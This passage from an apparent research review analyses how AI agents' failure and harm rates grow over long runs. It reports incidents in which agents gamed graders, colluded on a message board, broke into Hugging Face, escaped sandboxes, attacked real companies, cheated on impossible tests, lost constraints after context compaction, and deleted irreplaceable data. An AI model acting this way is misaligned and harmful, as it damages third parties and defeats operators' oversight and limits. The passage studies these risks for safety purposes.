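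This holds for the invented tasks. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability $\tfrac12 \times 0.9^2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5^2 = 53\%$, the same as the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks (1,060 of 2,000). The shift is one doubling of task length, so the estimate is $k = 1$, and the mixture no longer distorts it. With $k = 2$, two successes at one hour would be as likely as one success at 1.4 hours, and with $k = 0.5$, as likely as one at four hours.

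If repeated runs of the same task nearly always end the same way, tasks of the same length must differ greatly in difficulty. Differences that large would make the pooled curve very flat if each task had a constant failure rate. If the pooled curve is steeper than that, the curves of the individual tasks must be steeper too, so $k$ is above one. In METR's data, repeated runs by one model on one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao takes the 83% figure from Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis.

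### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to the two public releases of METR's run-by-run data, TH1.0 and TH1.1. TH1.0 contains 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and TH1.1 contains 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check of the first. Zhao could analyse 33 models in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1.

A falling rate requires a shift $1/k$ above one. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above one in any of Zhao's main analyses. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling rate, which is weaker than evidence against one. But the result removes the support for a falling rate that the Weibull fits seemed to give.

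For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lie entirely below one, which points to a rising rate.

| Runs compared in Zhao's analysis | Intervals below one, TH1.0 | Intervals below one, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human timings | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
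| Only tasks with estimated times | none available | 0 of 6 |

The result for the newer release is fragile. METR usually timed several engineers on each task, but Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had only an expert's estimate of the time. When Zhao separated the two kinds of task, the evidence for a rising failure rate disappeared in both groups. The smaller samples widened the intervals, but the estimates of $1/k$ also moved towards a constant rate. The median $1/k$ across all eligible models was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones. Pooling the two kinds of task may have created part of the apparent rise.

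A separate analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, gives a similar average. The length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding was about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which a single run has a 50% chance. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, and a ratio of 2.3 corresponds to $k$ of about 1.6.

Individual estimates vary widely. For GPT-5 in the older release, runs from different batches give a shift of 0.30 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54), or $k$ of about 3.3. With that shape, the hazard rate would rise about fivefold each time the task length doubled. This seems too steep to come from anything that happens within a single run, and suggests that longer tasks are also harder for reasons that have little to do with running time. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, the shift is 0.57, but its interval of 0.28 to 1.05 includes a constant rate.

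### The assumption that a long task is a short one continued

Zhao's method assumes, among other things, that two runs of the same task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. Runs launched together can fail together, for example because of a fault in shared infrastructure, and this extra agreement would look like a rising failure rate, so Zhao also compared runs from batches started at least an hour apart. Direct checks found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but they were weak. In simulations, they detected a true correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

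The mix of difficulties must also be the same at every length, and the testers' choice of which tasks to rerun must not have changed that mix more at some lengths than at others. METR's log-logistic curve must describe the pooled success rate. Random errors in the human timings threaten the finding of a rising rate less, because they generally push the estimated shift up, towards a falling rate. The direction of the result does not depend on the Weibull shape. Zhao proves a version that lets the hazard rate vary freely, and there too an interval below one counts against a rate that never rises.

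The hardest assumption to defend is that a task which takes a person $t$ minutes behaves like a longer task stopped after $t$ minutes. Each task in METR's data has only one length, so no analysis of the data can test this. A two-day programming job may require design decisions that a ten-minute repair does not. In that case, $k$ above one would mean only that difficulty grows faster than human working time, and an agent could be as reliable in the last hour of the job as in the first.

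The assumption is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, since the longer tasks would contain fifteen times as much work in which to fail. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit both readings and calls for experiments that run the same task at several lengths, repeat each run and plant errors.

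*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark built partly this way, with families of tasks that require more and more steps. It also warns against looking for a single breaking point, because agents that control a body may fail abruptly after a few actions, while web agents can remain reliable over a similar number.

### Errors that breed errors

An earlier experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The hundredth turn is no harder than the first, and the model needs no plan or outside knowledge. The researchers also checked each addition against the model's own previous total, even if that total was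 wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. Under these conditions, the rate of new errors rises during a run, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks cannot explain the increase.

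To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the history of earlier turns shown to the model. When every answer in the history was correct, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell steadily as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models coped better with long histories but were no less affected by wrong answers in them.

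The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. GPT-5, which also reasons first, could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, or about one mistake per 10,000 additions if its error rate was constant. Current agents mostly use reasoning models, so the experiment with non-reasoning models probably overstates how fast agents' error rates rise from this cause. But an agent's mistakes also remain in files and settings, and reasoning afresh will not remove them.

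The researchers looked for the same pattern in published records of failed runs on more realistic tests. They estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such records are wrong is subjective.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly small or older models on four kinds of artificial task at several lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step described success better than either a straight line or a sudden drop. Mittal nevertheless concludes that the hazard rate rises, because accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. This inference is doubtful because, if one mistake spoils the steps after it, accuracy falls along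 the run even when the chance of a first mistake stays constant.

One of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence, because every step is alike and a longer run is a shorter one continued. An agent must follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to learn where the next is. DeepSeek-V3 always reached the end of chains of two and four nodes, but succeeded in only 67% of runs with eight nodes and 27% with sixteen. If the failure rate per node were constant and matched the eight-node result, it would have succeeded in 82% of runs with four nodes and 45% with sixteen. The failure rate therefore appears to rise as the run goes on. However, all the success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 trials, and some of the weaker models did better on sixteen nodes than on eight.

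Shortening the visible history helped in the running-sum task, where the model needs only the latest total, but made success fall faster with length in Mittal's tasks. Hiding old text removes old mistakes, but it may also remove the model's notes on the steps it took.

### Mistakes in realistic runs

In records of more realistic work, errors cluster strongly. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, every step is labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

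These results don't prove that one error causes the next, because nobody assigned the errors at random. The software figures would also arise if errors were independent within each run, with each step having a 40% chance of being wrong in about one run in eight and no chance in the others. That extreme is unlikely, but a mixture of hard tasks and errors that cause other errors would also fit the figures. Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. This decline supports the idea that errors cause later errors, although two judging models agreed only moderately well on which mistakes were new.

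The original difficulty recurs in studies that sort tasks by length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks equally among four ranges of how long a human would take, and ran each task three times with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. With the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes and 52.1% on longer tasks.

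For most models, the figures from Khanal and colleagues do not support their conclusion that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. They assume that a task in the 30-to-120-minute range has about four times as many steps as a short one, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than this, including Mistral 24B, which had a success rate of 63% against a predicted 30%. Qwen3 30B did worse, with 22% against a predicted 33%. Average success did not fall between the two longest ranges.

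Human working time was also a poor guide to how much work the agents had to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls. As tasks got longer, the average score, which includes credit for partial completion, fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, but from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering.

A result for GLM-4.5 Air bears directly on Zhao's doubtful assumption. The model failed before completing the first part of the job in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute such increases to errors that persist from step to step. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks begin with harder or larger parts. If so, they are not just short tasks with more steps added.

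### Failing and doing harm can follow different curves

All these curves describe failures to complete a task or mistakes in carrying it out. The rate of harmful actions could rise while the rate of failure falls, or the reverse. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, some in runs that passed their tests. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark scored the task as solved, so a success curve would not record this run as a failure.

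A survival curve for task failure also ends at the failure, but the agent often continues. After the first mistake, agents in these runs went on issuing new actions or declared the job done 73% of the time. An agent that can no longer succeed can still delete files for hours, and METR's horizons don't measure that exposure. Rahman and colleagues report that many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs. To estimate a hazard rate from that, an analyst would need to know how many chances to do damage the agents had early and late in their runs.

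## What makes dangerous actions more frequent in long runs

The rate of hazardous events, $\lambda$, depends on both the agent and its surroundings, and a simple formula separates the two. If an agent meets $m$ dangerous opportunities per hour and acts on each with probability $a$, then

$$\lambda = m\,a.$$

An agent with the earlier example's rate of 0.02 events per hour could meet an opportunity every two hours and act on one in 25, or meet one every 40 hours and act on four out of five. If a company moved both agents to a system with an opportunity every two hours, the first agent's rate would stay at 0.02 and the second's would rise to 0.4.

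Published rates often mix $a$ with a third quantity, the chance $b$ that the environment lets the action take effect. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates the two. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another test, 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt but only three succeeded. Counting only successes would make the second agent look much safer (12% against 41%), although it made attempts at least as often. The separation isn't perfect, because what an agent attempts depends on what the environment offers and what it has already blocked.

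### The attack on Hugging Face

In the largest documented case of agents turning to dangerous actions, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Every agent had its own sandbox without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

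METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the internal service from which all the agents installed software. Other agents found the request and replied, and they began using the service as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some got onto the internet and found Hugging Face users' login credentials, and about 700 joined the attack that followed. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until July 20.

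The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check these records, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

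OpenAI names four contributing patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Training probably strengthened the first. Some agents received rewards during training for answers they got by probing the systems around them, and such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model.

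The message board raised both $m$ and $a$. An agent that read it learned of credentials and weaknesses it might never have found alone, and also came under the influence of other agents. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board around the time of the attack joined in. Participation had been about 20% until one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. A model that added up the rates of independent agents would have predicted scattered incidents, not hundreds of agents attacking the same company on the same day.

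### Impossible tasks and persistence

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke turns these figures into a ratio. If the agents discussed $D$ tasks in all, they discussed a share $0.93D/198$ of the never-solved tasks and $0.07D/700$ of the others, so

$$\frac{0.93D/198}{0.07D/700} \approx 47.$$

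A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. The unknown $D$ cancels out of this ratio, which could be anywhere from 44 to 51 because 93% is rounded. If agents had discussed all 198 never-solved tasks, they would have discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

The ratio compares tasks, not hours or attempts. An agent usually works longer on a task it can't solve, so some of the difference may come from longer exposure at the same hazard rate. A discussion on the board is also not an attack. The comparison is blurred further because a task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible, and some "solved" tasks may be impossible by the intended route. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, while only 22% of the tasks had never been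 solved.

Still, a ratio of 47 is too large to dismiss. It could arise if an agent tries permitted approaches first and considers forbidden ones only after those fail. The agent would then rarely consider forbidden approaches on a solvable task, but would always do so on an impossible one unless it gave up first. A weak preference for permitted methods would be enough to keep such an agent within its limits on most tasks, but it would exceed them on the rest. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they continued.

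Persistence can matter even when the main task is going well. In an earlier case that OpenAI describes, an agent had found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the result only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to publish the result. Earlier models gave up on the submission, but they were also less able to find such weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of ability.

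Impossible tasks turn up in other incidents too. Of the 22 that Bouke audited, six involved a task that the agent could not complete within its limits, and the reports are unclear on this for another nine. Nobody has published how often agents receive impossible tasks and nothing goes wrong, so these counts are not enough to estimate how likely an impossible task is to lead to an incident.

OpenAI also compared agents by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model may write while working on a problem. Participation in the message board rose with effort. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing about zero participation at the three lowest of seven settings and about 7% at the highest. Participation would rise if each additional hour of work added some risk, but also if agents became more reckless as they worked. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to divide participation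 by the amount of reasoning at each setting, but the chart ranks the settings without giving those amounts.

A pre-registered study that Bouke cites seems to contradict this. It found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 trajectories run at low and maximal effort. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, well below 7%.

Bouke's explanation, presented as an interpretation, is that the two settings differed in both $a$ and $b$. The tasks in the 840 trajectories were solvable, so the agents had little reason to look for another way to complete them. The harness also blocked the prohibited tools, so $b$ was zero and no violation could take effect, however often an agent tried. ExploitGym had many tasks without a known solution and a sandbox with real weaknesses. The study did record more probing of the rules at maximal effort in every condition,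 so effort may have raised $a$ in both settings. The runs also differed in length, with the 840 trajectories stopping after 20 or 32 turns and many of OpenAI's agents running for several days. A direct test would vary effort on impossible tasks while keeping the sandbox the same.

### Constraints that agents lose along the way

An agent can become more dangerous even on a solvable task if it loses track of what it is not allowed to do. Ying and colleagues tested this in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which Bouke summarises. They ran every combination of three factors: how much pressure the agent was under to reach its goal, whether its constraints were intact or weakened, and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. They counted a run as a loss of control if the agent caused an observable effect beyond its boundary.

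In 1,200 of the trajectories, the four combinations of constraint and opportunity gave loss-of-control rates of 0%, 0%, 9.33% and 55%. The likeliest reading is that agents without an opportunity never lost control, and that weakening the constraint made agents with an opportunity about six times as likely to lose control. Bouke says the effect appeared only when a weakened constraint coincided with an opportunity, presumably the 55% combination, but "only" is too strong if another combination reached 9.33%.

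Ying and colleagues also ran the experiment in ten other high-risk fields, where the rate was 62%. It fell to zero when they restored the original constraint but left the dangerous tools in place. Since the opportunities were the same, the constraint must have changed how the agents responded to them.

The rate was 87% when context compaction left out the limits on what the agent was authorised to do, and this is the figure most relevant to long runs. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a run with a summary so that the agent doesn't exceed its context window, which a short run may never need. If each of the 47 context resets in Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day campaign had had a 1% chance of losing a particular constraint (an invented figure), the probability of keeping it through all 47 would have been only 62%. Keeping constraints in a file helps, but someone must first recognise which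 sentences are constraints.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* examines a milder case, in which the constraint is still in the conversation history. In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After a long stretch of unrelated, harmless conversation, the user asks it to continue but doesn't repeat the approval requirement, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking.

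The benchmark has 103 such scenarios. Each has four versions, which vary the length of the history and whether the current request repeats the constraint. The table gives the share of GPT-5.5's runs that completed the task but broke the constraint.

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint repeated in the current request | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Constraint only in the earlier conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

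Violations became common only when the agent had to recall a constraint from far back in its history. Neither a long history nor leaving the constraint unrepeated increased violations by itself. The researchers paired each run with one in which the request repeated the constraint, and attributed a violation to forgetting only if the paired run was safe. Such violations occurred in 11.5% of pairs for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 6.4 to 17.1%), between 6.8% and 9.1% for four other large models, and 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

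The paper measures exposure in safety-critical opportunities, so hours of harmless conversation don't add to exposure, but they can raise the chance of a violation at the next opportunity. If a user resumed ten different tasks in this way, each with an independent 12.4% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be 73%. It would be lower if the same few kinds of task caused most of the violations. The benchmark compares only two history lengths, so it cannot show whether the risk rises steadily or jumps at some point.

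OpenAI saw the same weakness in use, where its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. A model it trained specifically to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. The GHOST researchers instead built a defence that adds the old constraint to the new request and checks each action before it executes. With this defence, GPT-5.5 committed no violations in five repetitions of the benchmark, but the benchmark has only 103 distinct scenarios, so the true rate could still be 2 or 3%.

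### Abler agents meet more dangers

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but it also reads more and gets further into its task, so it comes across more that could mislead it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* measures this exposure by recording whether each planted danger reached the agent. The researchers gave 16 models 618 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps, with up to six versions of each task: a clean one, versions with a single danger, and one with every danger that fitted the task.

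The four kinds of danger were a request from someone with no authority to change the task, instructions hidden in a record, a request that required changing an app outside the task, and an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. The better a model did on the clean tasks, the more of the planted requests it came across. Gemini 3.8 Flash came across requests without authority in 98% of runs. A weak agent may therefore look safe because it never came across the planted request.

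Among tasks that a model could solve in the clean version, stronger models lost a smaller share to ambiguous errors but tended to lose a larger share to unauthorised requests and to changes outside the task. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 96.6% of the clean tasks and 96.2% of those with an ambiguous error, but only 45.6% of those with an unauthorised request.

The paper concludes that dangers reduce the success of the strongest models most, which is true in percentage points but not in proportion. When all the dangers were present, the five best models fell from solving 92.9% of tasks to 46.3%, a drop of 46.7 points, while the five weakest dropped 24.5 points. But the weakest solved far fewer tasks to begin with, so they lost 56% of their successes, compared with 50% for the strongest. Models of similar ability also differed widely. With all the dangers present, GPT-6 Astra still solved 72.5% of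 tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had done slightly better on the clean tasks, solved 27.5%.

These are rates of task failure, but the researchers also counted irreversible effects outside the task's scope, which are closer to hazardous events. These effects occurred in 1.5% of clean runs and 20% of runs with all the dangers. The agents were the same in both, so the difference comes from what they encountered.

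Averaged over the 16 models, unauthorised requests lowered the success rate by 31.8 points, changes outside the task by 15.9, ambiguous errors by 12.9 and hidden instructions by 6.7. Together, the four dangers lowered it by 38.2 points, less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate effects.

Part of the gap arises because an agent can fail each task only once. If the dangers had acted independently, the average success rate would have fallen from 69.5% to about 21%, a loss of roughly 48 points. The actual loss was another 10 points smaller, so the dangers tended to cause failures on the same tasks. Removing one danger may therefore help less than a test of that danger alone would suggest, because another would have spoiled many of the same runs. Dangers may also have combined to cause failures that none of them caused alone. Of the types of failure that the researchers recorded in runs with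 all the dangers, 18.9% did not appear in any matching run with a single danger. They treat this as an upper limit on true interactions.

The researchers invented the dangers, and small details of their design affected the results. Hidden instructions reduced a model's clean successes by 3.6% when they were in an email and by 24.3% when they were in a text message. The runs were also short, with at most 70 steps. An agent that works for days will probably read more messages and meet more dangers, but this experiment did not test that.

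### How much models differ

Four incidents at Anthropic show how differently models can behave in similar conditions. All happened in cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and four different Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. We can't calculate a hazard rate from these lengths without knowing how many equally long runs ended harmlessly, but the transcripts show when the trouble started.

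In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without success. It then searched more widely, found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and attacked it. This happened at action 1,816 of 2,074, which fits the idea that agents turn to forbidden approaches once the permitted ones have failed. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had committed by action 67 to the plan that led it to publish a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

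Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations, including a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated limits and a set of tasks that an agent couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. An action counted as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system.

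| Model | Runs of the hacking exercise with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasises, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The ranking also depends on the situation. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Using a single number for each model's propensity to do harm would hide this difference.

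These percentages don't measure the accident rate in ordinary use. Anthropic says the program running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's written reasoning also treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in real deployments, so the exercise estimates $a$ for one kind of opportunity but not $m$. If one run in 10,000 involved such a situation and the percentages carried over, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action in about 8 runs per 100,000 and Opus 5 in about 3.

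Instructions can make a larger difference than the choice of model. None of the prompts in the original incidents specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack. When Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript, the model engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of attempts. Adding evidence that the company was real left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of those attempts only read data. A firm prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI similarly found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions that its customers use.

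## Finishing, stopping and crossing a limit as competing endings

An agent can take dangerous actions only while it is running. The Poisson formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the agent works for a fixed time regardless of events. An agent may finish its job on the third attempt, give up on the tenth or break out of its sandbox on the twentieth, and whichever happens first usually rules out the others. Medical statisticians call such outcomes competing risks, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. Bouke applies the same mathematics to agents.

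### Four ways for a run to end

Bouke's model measures exposure in attempts. An attempt can end the run in four ways, each with its own hazard rate.

| Hazard rate | How the run ends | What mainly changes the rate |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | The agent finishes the task within its limits | The agent's ability, and whether the task is possible |
| $g$ | The agent makes a safe stop | Instructions, training and a working way to stop |
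| $d$ | A monitor ends the run | How reliably the monitor reacts |
| $e$ | The agent causes an out-of-scope effect | The agent's conduct and the barriers around it |

(Here $d$ is not the detection probability from the earlier formula, and $e$ is not the base of natural logarithms.) If none of these happens, the agent tries again until it has used its budget of $K$ attempts.

Write $h = s + g + d + e$ for the chance that an attempt ends the run in any way. If the rates are constant, the run is still going after $t-1$ attempts with probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$, so an out-of-scope effect comes at attempt $t$ with probability $e(1-h)^{t-1}$. Adding this up over all $K$ attempts gives

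$$F(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e\,(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1-h)^K\right].$$

As the budget grows, $F(K)$ approaches $e/h$, the share of all endings that are out-of-scope effects. This share only approximates the accident risk, because an out-of-scope effect may be harmless and an agent can also do harm with actions its operator authorised.

In an invented case, $e = 0.001$, $s = 0.02$, $g = 0.004$ and $d = 0.005$, so $h = 0.03$.

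| Attempts allowed | Out-of-scope effect | Finished | Safe stop | Stopped by monitor | Still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 52.1% | 10.4% | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| No limit | 3.3% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

If nothing else could end the run, the risk over 1,000 attempts would be 63% instead of 3.3%. But the ceiling applies only to a single run. An agent that starts a new task whenever it finishes or gives up faces the same $e$ at every attempt, so its risk over 1,000 attempts is also 63%.

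The ceiling is also higher for impossible tasks. With $s = 0$ and the other rates unchanged, $e/h$ triples from 3.3% to 10%. The risk rises even if the agent is no more inclined to break its limits at each attempt, because it can no longer end the run harmlessly by finishing the task.

### Attempting and succeeding

The rate $e$ is the product $ab$, where $a$ is now the rate per attempt at which the agent tries an out-of-scope action, and $b$ is still the chance that the environment lets such an action take effect. In the invented case, the agent might try an out-of-scope action once in 100 attempts, and the sandbox might block nine out of ten of these actions. A blocked action does not end the run, so the agent can try again.

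Instructions and training act mainly on $a$, and Bouke assigns them mostly to the developer. The operator has more control over $b$, through isolation, permissions, careful password handling, and ensuring that a fictional target does not share a real company's name. Halving either factor halves $e$. Experimenters can also fix one factor to measure the other. In *The Missing Boundary*, $b$ was one because the unsafe action always worked when the environment offered it. A permitted route to the goal also stayed open.

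### How many attempts to allow

Suppose that a company accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of an out-of-scope effect per run. Solving $F(K) \le \varepsilon$ for $K$ gives the largest budget it can allow:

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at least $e/h$, the company doesn't need to limit the number of attempts, because even an endless run stays within the tolerance. For the invented case and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives $\ln 0.7 / \ln 0.97 = 11.7$, so the agent may make 11 attempts. The limit is higher for agents that stop more readily.

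| Safe-stop rate $g$ | Risk with no limit | Largest budget for a 1% risk | Runs finished within that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 3.3% | 11 attempts | 19.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 18 attempts | 20.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.9% | No limit needed | 18.9% |

The last column hardly changes because, at constant rates, the ratio of finished runs to out-of-scope effects is $s/e$, which is 20 to 1 here, regardless of the budget, the monitor or the safe-stop rate. With a 1% tolerance, therefore, at most 20% of runs can finish. Stopping earlier makes each run safer but doesn't improve this ratio. Halving $e$ is more useful because it raises the budget from 11 attempts to 29 and the share of finished runs to 39%.

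Safe stopping does better than this if the agent stops mainly when it has little chance of finishing. Raising $g$ from 0.004 to 0.05 on impossible tasks alone would cut their risk from 10% to 1.8% without reducing the number of tasks finished. The benefit depends on whether agents can recognise such tasks and whether they then stop.

### Whether agents stop when they should

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested agents on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. The researchers took existing tasks, changed the tests to contradict the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. On realistic software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. Agents were instructed to stop if they found a faulty test, but the harness kept returning test results and prompting them for another submission.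 When the researchers added a command that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

If the command didn't change GPT-5's inclination to cheat, GPT-5 must have raised the flag first in five-sixths of the runs in which it would otherwise have cheated. But Bouke points out that a new option may also change what an agent tries, so the drop in cheating could reflect a higher $g$, a lower $a$ or both. Counting the flags would help to distinguish these explanations.

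Other changes in *ImpossibleBench* acted more clearly on one factor. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, since agents could no longer tailor their code to them, but it also lowered success on the original tasks. On shorter problems, replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85% to 1%, though o3 still cheated in 33% of tasks with the strictest prompt. The agents cheated by breaking a specification inside a sandbox, so the figures don't measure how often agents cause out-of-scope effects elsewhere.

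An agent may need to be told when it must quit, as well as that it can. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as granting someone access to a house without enough information to identify the person. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Under this stricter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled. However, the researchers chose every scenario for its danger, so the small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work, where such an agent might quit needlessly.

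Agents also fail to notice that a task is impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three models on existing tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks, and a human check of a sample indicated that about 95% were impossible. The share of tasks on which a model wrongly went ahead ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the share fell as low as 2.6%, perhaps because the planner has to list the necessary tools before the other model uses them. A planner that rejected every task would score 0%, so a low figure is good only if the same pair seldom rejects possible tasks.

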